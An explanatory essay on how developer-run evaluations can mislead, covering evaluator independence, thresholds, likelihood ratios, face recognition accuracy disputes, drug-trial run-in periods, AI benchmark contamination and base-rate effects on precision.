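# How self-run evaluations can be designed to favour the developer

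## What a self-run evaluation is and which choices shape its result

In a self-run evaluation, a developer tests its own product, or commissions and arranges the test, and then publishes the results. Drug companies run trials of their own medicines, makers of face recognition software publish accuracy figures, and AI companies release a system card with each new model that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran on it. Most of the figures in these documents are true, but they can still mislead, because designing a test requires a series of choices, and some sets of choices produce a good result almost regardless of how good the product is.

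### Who controls the test

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the whole evaluation itself. Pfizer designed and conducted the 2020 trial of the Covid-19 vaccine it had developed with BioNTech, analysed the data and wrote the paper. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of its Claude model, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

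In a commissioned evaluation, the developer chooses the outside assessors and sets their terms. Drug makers, for example, often hire contract research organisations to run their trials. OpenAI described its terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish, which is understandable for a company with confidential information to protect but also gives it control over what the public learns from their work.

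Calling an evaluation independent does little to show that it is. In *Clearview AI Accuracy Test Report*, Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) called their test of a face search engine independent. They included their biographies but did not say who had chosen or paid them. BuzzFeed News found that Clearview used the report in a sales pitch to a Florida police department.

In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer controls the method, the choice of testers and the publication of results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' face recognition software on its own collections of images and publishes the scores itself. Clearview first entered such a test in 2021, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*. In medicine, a University of Oxford team used public money to run the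 RECOVERY trial, which found in 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independent AI evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also have the means to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to evaluate successive models.

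Many outside tests are not fully independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats in-house, contracted and independent evaluation as points on a spectrum, and recent work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, falls between the two ends. For its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) took no payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed it off. Anthropic had a right of veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did not use it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave unusually deep access and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the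 redactions. On a strict definition, none of the three is fully independent, because Anthropic had some power over publication each time, but it would be a mistake to treat them as equivalent to in-house results.

Payment also makes it harder to separate self-run evaluations from independent ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. A month before that update, Anthropic had agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund such work. Whether payment actually biases results, an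 effect researchers call sponsorship bias, is a separate empirical question.

### The choices every test involves

Whoever is in charge, someone has to decide at least seven things.

- The claim, or what a good result would establish. "Accurate" might mean that face recognition software finds the right person, or that it leaves strangers alone.
- The test set: the items, people or tasks on which the testers try the product. Passport photographs are easier to match than stills from a shop camera.
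- The threshold and other settings. Amazon's Rekognition software reported matches above 80% confidence by default, while Amazon advised 95% for police work; Clearview fixed its own level at 99.6%. (Each company has its own confidence scale, so the numbers do not compare directly.) With an AI model, the settings include which version the testers run, with which tools and safeguards, and how hard they work to draw out what it can do, which evaluators call elicitation.
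- The comparator, meaning the rival product, drug or earlier version against which the testers measure. Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself.
- The scoring rule. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5, its safeguards blocked some of their prompts. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes, testers who reached the model through its programming interface could count a blocked prompt as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and score that answer instead. The two rules can give the same product different scores.
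- The assessors who apply the rule, and how the developer found and paid them.
- What to publish: which results, in how much detail, and with which of the earlier choices spelled out.

An honest tester has to make all these decisions too, and there is seldom a single right answer, but readers can fairly ask what the tester decided. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends disclosing the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Published reports often fall short of this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed this kind of information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated, but only 0.15 on how the developer or organisation had selected and paid the assessors, which 17 of them did not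 disclose at all. The scores measure only disclosure, so a well-run test with a terse report would score badly.

### Two kinds of error

Several of these choices affect the result through the errors that a yes-or-no system can make. Suppose a company tests face recognition software on 200 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The counts might be as follows.

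| | Software reports a match | Software reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Different people | 5 false positives | 95 true negatives | 100 |

A false positive is a match the software reports between strangers, and a false negative is a real match it misses. Sensitivity is the share of real matches it finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of stranger pairs it flags as matches, here 5 out of 100, or 5%.

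The software gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above a set threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the real matches but also flags more pairs of strangers. At a low threshold, the software might find 98 of the 100 real matches and flag 20 of the 100 stranger pairs, while at a higher one it might find 70 and flag 1. The company could then advertise that its software finds 98% of matches, and elsewhere that it confuses only one pair of strangers in a hundred. Both figures would be true, but they come from different thresholds, so no customer could get both at once.

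A tester who uses only same-person pairs leaves the second row empty, so they have no false positive rate to report. Even the full table isn't enough to calculate precision, the share of reported matches that will be correct in use, because that depends on how common real matches are among the pairs customers submit.

### What a pass is worth

Most readers of a self-run evaluation conclude that the product passed. How much that should change their opinion of the product depends on the likelihood ratio, which announcements seldom include. This is the probability that a good product would pass, divided by the probability that a poor one would.

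likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass if good) ÷ P(pass if poor)

"Good" and "poor" here mean good or poor at whatever the developer claims for the product. If good products pass a test 99% of the time and poor ones pass 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence that a product is good. If poor products pass only 10% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9, and a pass is much stronger evidence.

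A reader multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave the product beforehand. Someone who thought the product equally likely to be good or poor (odds of 1 to 1) should move from 50% to about 52% if it passes the first test, or to about 91% if it passes the second. A reader who began at 20% would end at about 22% or 71%. In the table of photographs, the ratio is sensitivity divided by false positive rate, or 90% ÷ 5% = 18, so the software is 18 times as likely to report a match for photographs of the same person as for photographs of two strangers.

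The good products did equally well on both tests. Only the poor products' chance of passing changed. This chance matters most because a developer can raise it through almost any of the seven choices without changing the product. Adding more easy tests does not make up for it. Ten passes at a ratio of 1.1 would multiply to about 2.6 if the tests were fully independent, well below the ratio for a single pass on the harder test. Real test suites overlap, so the combined ratio would usually be even lower.

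A failure on the easy test would have been informative, because good products fail it 1% of the time and poor ones 10%. It would have lowered an even-handed reader's confidence that the product is good from 50% to about 9%, but a developer has the least reason to publish that result.

Readers won't be given these percentages for a real test, but a rough guess is usually enough. If last year's version or a crude rival would also have passed, the ratio is close to 1, and the pass is little evidence for or against the product. A product can be strong even when the test it passed was weak. In NIST's 2021 test of whether two photographs show the same person, Clearview's software scored above 99% across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. FindBiometrics reported that it was later the most accurate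 American entry in every category of NIST's test of searches through millions of faces.

### Flattering design, fraud and honest error

Flattering design differs from fabrication, in which someone invents or alters the data to produce a false figure. It yields a true figure that anyone could reproduce by repeating the test in the same way, but that figure is misleading. Ordinary marketing makes less specific claims than either. In 2024, Anthropic described its Claude 3 Opus model as showing "near-human levels of comprehension", which no particular test result could have disproved, whereas the model's score of 86.8% on a set of multiple-choice questions could be checked.

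In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan judged that outright fraud among AI companies is rare and that their specific claims about test scores are almost always correct, even when the headline is misleading. This is one researcher's judgement and he gives no count, but his examples support it. One of them shows how hard it is to tell an honest error from a deliberate choice. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. OpenAI had since released better versions, and a newer one beat Opus on more than half of the shared tests. Anthropic had added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan thought it was not unreasonable to use the old figures, and in his own use he found Claude 3 slightly better anyway.

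The staff may have followed a convention, been in a hurry, or liked how the older numbers looked. The published record fits all three explanations, and readers do not have the internal messages that might settle the question. Bias towards the developer can arise without anyone intending it, because people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them. Mistakes that favour the product are therefore more likely to survive than those that hurt it, so honest errors need not cancel out over many tests.

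The designer's intent does not change a test's likelihood ratio. If poor products pass the test 90% of the time, they do so whether its designer was cunning, careless or rushed, so a reader who wants to know about the product can ignore motive. Intent does matter for blame and for the law, and it may also matter for how far to trust a developer on choices it has not disclosed.

### Why developers test their own products

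Often only the developer can run an evaluation. Before release, nobody else has the product, and the developer needs results early enough to fix faults. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which presents the practice of leading AI companies, therefore assigns the main risk assessment to internal teams and a complementary role to outsiders. Some tests also need equipment that outsiders lack. To find out how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a malicious user retrained them, OpenAI did the retraining itself. It asked outside assessors to review the method because few organisations beyond the big AI companies could have repeated the retraining. Access can stay unequal after release. Safeguards hindered independent testers of Fable 5, but Anthropic can choose to test a configuration without them.

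Cost is another reason developers evaluate their own products. A large drug trial is expensive, and the company that hopes to sell the drug has the clearest reason to pay for it. In AI, many would-be independent assessors are small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies whose products they test, according to *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* from Tech Policy Press.

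The law also requires American drug makers to supply evidence from well-controlled trials before they can sell a new medicine. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act among the rules that its risk assessments must satisfy. The European code requires an independent assessment in some circumstances.

Outsiders do evaluate products once they are on sale. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that evaluated the social effects of AI models after release, and 211 of them, about 85%, came entirely from third parties. By the time such evaluations appear, many buyers and journalists have read the developer's figures.

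## Test sets that are too easy

A test set is too easy when a poor product would pass it about as often as a good one, so that the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1. Such a set can still be hard for people. Nearly everyone would fail an olympiad mathematics paper, but a student who had memorised the answers would pass it easily.

A test set can be too easy because the error that users fear cannot occur on it, because its items are simpler than those the product will handle in use, or because the product has already seen the items. A single test can have more than one of these faults, and a face recognition test from 2019 may have had all three.

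### Sets on which the feared error cannot occur

Clearview AI sells police forces software that searches for a face in a gallery of images, which Clearview copied from social media and public websites. In a mated search, the person in the officer's photograph is in the gallery, and the software should find them. In a non-mated search, the person is not in the gallery, and the software should return nothing. If it returns someone anyway, the police may visit a person who has no connection to the case. Only non-mated searches show how often the software makes this mistake.

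In October 2019, Lippman and colleagues ran headshots of 834 legislators (all 535 members of Congress, 119 legislators from California and 180 from Texas) through Clearview's software. The gallery then held 2.8 billion images. The three panel members judged whether the two top-ranked matches for each legislator showed the right person, either by eye or from the web page where the picture had appeared. They found no wrong matches and rated Clearview "100% accurate", with no difference between racial and demographic groups.

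All 834 photographs brought back a picture of the right person, so all 834 people were already in the gallery. The panel therefore ran only mated searches, so it could not have seen the software name a stranger when the person in the photograph was absent from the gallery.

Suppose two search engines each find 99.9% of the people who are in their galleries. When the person is absent, one returns a stranger 1% of the time and the other 60% of the time. A police force would want to know which one it was buying, but both would do equally well on the panel's test. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the software rarely returns a stranger when the person is absent, which means it is no evidence for that claim.

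The 834 searches still had some value, because the software could have returned nothing or ranked a wrong face above the right one, and it did neither. When a test finds no errors in n independent tries, a common rule of thumb puts the true error rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 834 searches that limit is about 0.4%, so the software very probably made this kind of mistake in fewer than 1 in 250 searches for public figures with a clear headshot and many photographs online. The test included no non-mated searches, so the rule gives no limit on the error rate for those.

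Even the mated searches may have been easier than they looked. Haskins and Mac of BuzzFeed News pointed out that the gallery may already have contained the same headshots the panel used. If it did, part of the task was to find another copy of the same picture, which much cruder software could do.

#### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

Lippman and colleagues said they had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation campaigning to halt police use of face recognition. Snow (2018) described that earlier test in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare public photographs of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at a total cost of $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of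 the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

Both tests used photographs of politicians, but they measured opposite errors. Few members of Congress, if any, would be in a gallery of arrest photographs, so practically all of the ACLU's searches were non-mated. Its 28 errors in 535 searches are therefore a false positive rate of about 5%. Some politicians do appear in such galleries, as one Texan legislator in Clearview's test matched some arrest photographs because the police had arrested that person. The ACLU's set also had a flaw, because software that never reported a match would have passed it perfectly despite being useless.

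Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, but Amazon's statements differ on which threshold it recommended instead. Lippman and colleagues gave the figure as 95%, and an Amazon spokesperson wrote in an email that the company guided police customers to "at least 95% or higher", according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). But the day after the ACLU published its results, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud computing business, wrote that police should never go below 99%. Extracts from his post survive in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018).

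Biometric Update reported that Amazon then repeated the test at a 99% confidence threshold, with a gallery more than 30 times larger, and got no false matches of members of Congress.

The objection has merit. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told Route Fifty that he didn't think anybody would call the ACLU's threshold appropriate. In *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accused the ACLU of choosing an artificially low threshold and refusing to share its data. But the ACLU used the software's default threshold of 80%. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots*, the test also mirrored the way a sheriff's department in Oregon was using the software.

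The 5% figure is therefore fair evidence about Rekognition as Amazon shipped it, but very poor evidence about Rekognition at a 99% threshold. Amazon's figure of zero has a weakness too, because anybody can reach zero false matches by raising the threshold far enough. Raising it also makes the system miss more real matches, which Amazon's count of false matches does not measure.

A low threshold can also be reasonable. Grother gave the example of a man who would not give his name after police in Maryland arrested him following a shooting at a newspaper. In a case like that, he said, investigators can set the threshold at practically zero and check every candidate on the ranked list, because they have the time. A force that runs an enormous number of searches and has few people to check them needs a high threshold.

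#### Clearview's defence and its later results

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, told Haskins and Mac that the panel's test was harder than the ACLU's because it used the same photographs against a database more than 100,000 times larger. He is partly right, because a larger database contains more lookalikes that the system could rank above the right face. But a database copied from the web also contains many more pictures of each politician, which makes the right face easier to find. The extra lookalikes cause the most errors when the right face is missing, and the panel did not test that case. Snow, an ACLU lawyer, made the same point when he asked how often the system would return a false match for someone who was not in the database. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the organisation's name from its website but continued to cite the panel.

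NIST's later tests suggest that the software was still good. Clearview AI announced that, in the 2021 test of searches through large galleries, its software correctly matched 99.85% of police photographs in a gallery of 12 million and finished in the top ten of 328 algorithms in every category. Those rankings come from what NIST (2021) calls investigation mode, in which the software has no threshold and ranks its best candidates for a person to check. The score in that mode is a miss rate, so, like the panel's score, it covers only people who are in the gallery.

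NIST also runs the searches that the panel left out. It tested the version of the software Clearview submitted in June 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million people, and set the threshold so that 0.3% of non-mated searches returned a stranger. The software missed 0.23% of the people it should have found in frontal police photographs. It ranked 84th out of 547 algorithms, and the best missed 0.05%. A buyer can use the 0.3% and 0.23% figures together because they measure both kinds of error at the same threshold.

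The panel's conclusion may therefore have been true, even though its method could not support it. Some doubt remains, since NIST tested later versions of the software and used government photographs instead of billions of pictures from the web. But the evidence that Clearview's software is accurate comes from NIST's tests, and in 2019 there was little reason to believe it.

### Sets that are easier than real use

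NIST's figures also show how much a score depends on the photographs. The same software, searching a gallery of the same size at the same false positive rate of 0.3%, missed 0.23% of people in frontal police photographs, 1.7% in webcam pictures and 12.9% in profile photographs. A developer could truthfully report a miss rate about 56 times lower by testing only on frontal photographs instead of only on profiles. Snow also objected to the 2019 test because the police seldom have a clean headshot of the person they are looking for.

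#### A detector for the wrong kind of text

A mismatch like this got the American company Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. For a time, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

According to the FTC's August 2025 *Complaint*, Workado had not tested the underlying model on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic prose. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, but its customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

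The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online. The best overall accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Their academic test set was a reasonable test of a detector for research abstracts, and it became too easy only when Workado used the score to sell a detector for blog posts.

In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, but 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it detected. An FTC official also said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human-written texts. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from the same test set, evenly split between human and AI text, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%. It would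 then miss nearly half of the AI texts and wrongly flag about one human text in 25. Its accuracy of 74.5% would be far below 98.3%, but well above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence for them when it makes them, under the terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

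#### A claim wider than any test

The face recognition company IntelliVision advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias". It also said that its anti-spoofing feature, which distinguishes a live face from a picture of one, ensured that no photograph or video could fool the system. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the company had no testing to support the claim about bias. The company had done some tests of the anti-spoofing feature, but the FTC considered them insufficient for so absolute a promise, and they had not covered how the feature worked for different demographic groups. It is hard to see what test would have been sufficient, because rejecting every fake in one collection does not show that the software would reject a new one.

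IntelliVision had also entered harder tests, submitting its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST found that the software's error rates varied with sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best at avoiding missed matches, although it had been telling trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the charge about bias even though people disagree about what the word means. He argued that a company that advertises "zero bias" without defining it must be able to back up every reasonable reading of the phrase, including equal error rates for all groups (Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). This seems a sensible rule for test sets generally. Unless a company makes a narrow, exact claim that a narrow test can support, it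 should have to pass the hardest test that a reasonable customer might have in mind. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC later made the order final.

#### Patients who leave before the counting starts

The choice of patients can make a drug trial easier. In many trials, people who qualify first go through a run-in period, when they all take a placebo or all take the drug. Only those who meet certain conditions at the end go on to randomisation, when researchers assign them by chance to the drug or the comparison group. The published results normally start from randomisation.

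Many people can leave during a run-in. University of Oxford researchers ran ASCEND, a trial of aspirin and fish oil in people with diabetes, mainly by post. More than 40% of the eligible people who entered its placebo run-in were never randomised, according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*. Most of them did not want to continue or did not return their questionnaires.

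The researchers had a good reason for letting them go. People in the drug group who stop taking their tablets get none of the benefit, so they make the drug group look more like the placebo group. Suppose a drug prevents 20% of heart attacks among those who take it, but 40% of the drug group don't take it. The measured benefit shrinks to about 12%. The trial would then need nearly three times as many people to detect it, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect. The ASCEND team expected a "catastrophic loss of statistical power" if they randomised everybody at once.

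A placebo run-in of this kind mostly screens out people who won't stick to a trial. A run-in on the drug itself can also screen out people the drug harms. Suppose 1,000 patients start on a drug and 200 stop taking it within a month because of side effects. The researchers then randomly assign 400 of the remaining 800 to stay on the drug, and 20 of those 400 later stop because of side effects. The researchers correctly report that 5% of the drug group stopped for this reason. But a doctor who starts new patients on the drug should expect about 24% to stop, because 20% will stop in the first month and 5% of the remaining 80% will stop later.

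Researchers can also use the run-in to remove people who get better on a placebo. *Randomized controlled trials*, a paper on who fails run-ins, lists this as one of several purposes that could introduce bias. Removing these patients tends to lower the placebo group's results and increase the drug's advantage.

How much run-ins distort results seems to vary by field. *Run-in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* found that trials with a run-in produced higher estimates of benefit and lower estimates of side effects. Those trials could exclude patients because of what happened to them during the run-in, which is the kind of selection most likely to make a drug look better than it is. Nine of the ten trials of risperidone and olanzapine, the two most popular antipsychotics for dementia, had a run-in. By contrast, *Effect of a Run-In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*,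 which compared cardiovascular trials with and without run-ins, found no significant difference in the drugs' measured effects and considered a difference of 6% to 10% possible but unlikely. It also found no sign of the advantages that people expect from a run-in, such as losing fewer participants later on.

#### When a narrow test is fair

Narrowing a test is legitimate when the developer narrows the claim to match. A company that makes passport gates can reasonably test them on people facing the camera. Researchers who want to know whether a drug works in people who take it can leave out those who won't. ASCEND addressed that question and reported how many people it lost. Someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know how well it works across everyone who is prescribed it, so the missing 40% matter to them.

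Readers therefore need to know what the testers removed and why, but often cannot find out. *Medication adherence during the run-in phase of clinical trials* found that trials frequently measured whether people took their tablets during the run-in, but that their methods were often open to bias and their public reports incomplete. A newer *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* recommends that researchers state what the run-in was for and the exact cut-off for staying in the trial.

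### Sets the product has already seen

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, and language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Test contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into that text. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

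Benchmark questions can get into a model's training data by accident or on purpose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes. Software that collects training text from the web may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers later train the model on example questions and answers, some of which closely resemble the benchmark's. A developer may also add the test items deliberately to raise the score. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases.

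OpenAI has described the problem in its own models. In 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and scores on the set became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI later stopped reporting these scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used one model to question three others about the problems: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the human programmer's original fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

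OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark was too hard. It reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and judged that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Those problems made up 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Even an able programmer would have little chance of solving such a problem without remembering the answer. In one of them, the checks required a setting with a particular name that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's published release notes.

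#### Old questions and fresh ones

*CoEval* (2026) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, training it until it had memorised 200 public science questions. The paper then compared this model with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o mini on those questions and on 100 new ones that tested the same ability.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
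| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

On the public questions the small model beat the better one by more than 15 points, but on the fresh questions it lost by 7. The small model scored 26 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones, and only part of that gap came from memorising. Before the extra training its gap was already about 10 points, perhaps because the public questions were a little easier. Subtracting that leaves about 16 points. The training also taught the model something useful, since its score on the fresh questions rose from 53% to 74%.

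Outsiders don't know what a commercial model has memorised, so they compare its scores on questions from before and after its training. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on mathematics competitions, as soon as they could after organisers released the problems. They found strong signs that the training data of most leading models had included the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition that many developers use as a benchmark.

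This kind of comparison is harder to interpret than the *CoEval* experiment, because one year's problems may be harder than another's. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Every model tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results for two other competitions were mixed or reversed. Only 29 of the problems, a fifth of the set, were recent enough to be new to every model. A single gap between old and new questions is therefore weak evidence of contamination, though a consistent gap across several competitions would be much stronger evidence.

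Altering the old questions avoids some of this difficulty. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with 89 programming tasks, each paired with a version that had slightly different requirements or starting code. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, and a drop of this size can come from heavy training on similar tasks as well as from training on the test itself. Qin and colleagues use "benchleaking" only for cases in which the test's own items entered the training data.

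Their most direct evidence of leaking comes from base models, which are language models that haven't yet had the final training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it carry on writing after it had answered. Some of the models wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the input. One copied a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the benchmark's own solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

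Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models they tested. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted average is better read as a lower bound, because a model that has memorised a question might have answered it correctly anyway. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, for example, dropped from 100% to under 4%, which is surely far below its real ability. A model can also have seen a question without reciting it in this experiment, so a low leakage figure doesn't prove that the training data were free of test questions.

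#### Keeping the questions secret

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. OpenAI says it will invest more in private benchmarks, and points out that contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark comes from public software that programmers everywhere use and discuss. But Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify the results of private benchmarks, and that whoever owns the questions can give some companies access and refuse others. Private benchmarks are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, offered $500,000 in prizes to attract questions.

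A less contaminated test may still have other faults. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

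## False positives and the base rate

A developer can test a product on hard, realistic, unseen items and still publish a misleading figure. The same number of errors can look very small or very large depending on what the developer divides it by, and the difference is greatest when the system looks for something rare, such as a wanted person in a shopping crowd.

### From sensitivity to precision

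Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a list of wanted people. The base rate is the share of cases in actual use that are what the system is looking for, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 wanted people. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

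The general formula follows from the same steps. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Out of N people, N × b are wanted, and the system flags N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) are not wanted, and the system flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

precision = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 900 times as likely for a wanted person as for anyone else (90% ÷ 0.1%), so it is very strong evidence. But before the alarm, the odds that a passer-by was wanted were only 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 900 brings them to about 1 to 11.

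Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a system meant to detect something rare. The developer could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate, because it makes about 101 mistakes in 100,000 decisions (100 false alarms and one missed person). A system that never raised an alarm would find no one but make only 10 mistakes, so it would be 99.99% accurate.

Precision is more informative, but it changes with the base rate even when the system stays the same. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision varies as follows.

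| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

Whoever assembles a test set also chooses its base rate. Testers often use equal numbers of positives and negatives, which is a sensible way to measure sensitivity and the false positive rate without collecting a huge number of items. But the precision from such a test is misleading if the developer publishes it. A buyer who reads that 99.9% of alarms were correct will find that 92% are wrong when the cameras are used on a street where 1 person in 10,000 is wanted.

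### Errors per face or errors per alarm

In live face recognition, software compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers when a score passes the threshold. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) bought its software from an outside company, but it chooses the settings and publishes its own results, so it faces the same choices as a developer reporting on its own product.

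A false alert rate depends on its denominator. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, defines the rate as the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. Strictly, a false positive rate would exclude people on the watchlist, but they are so few that this makes almost no difference. On this measure, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a very low rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, from more than three million faces.

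Critics prefer to divide the number of false alerts by the total number of alerts. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, illustrated the difference with a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, of which seven were wrong. That is an error rate of 0.081% per face and 87.5% per alert. The group pointed out that a police force could scan 100,000 people, raise 17 false alerts and no true ones, and still report an error rate of 0.017%.

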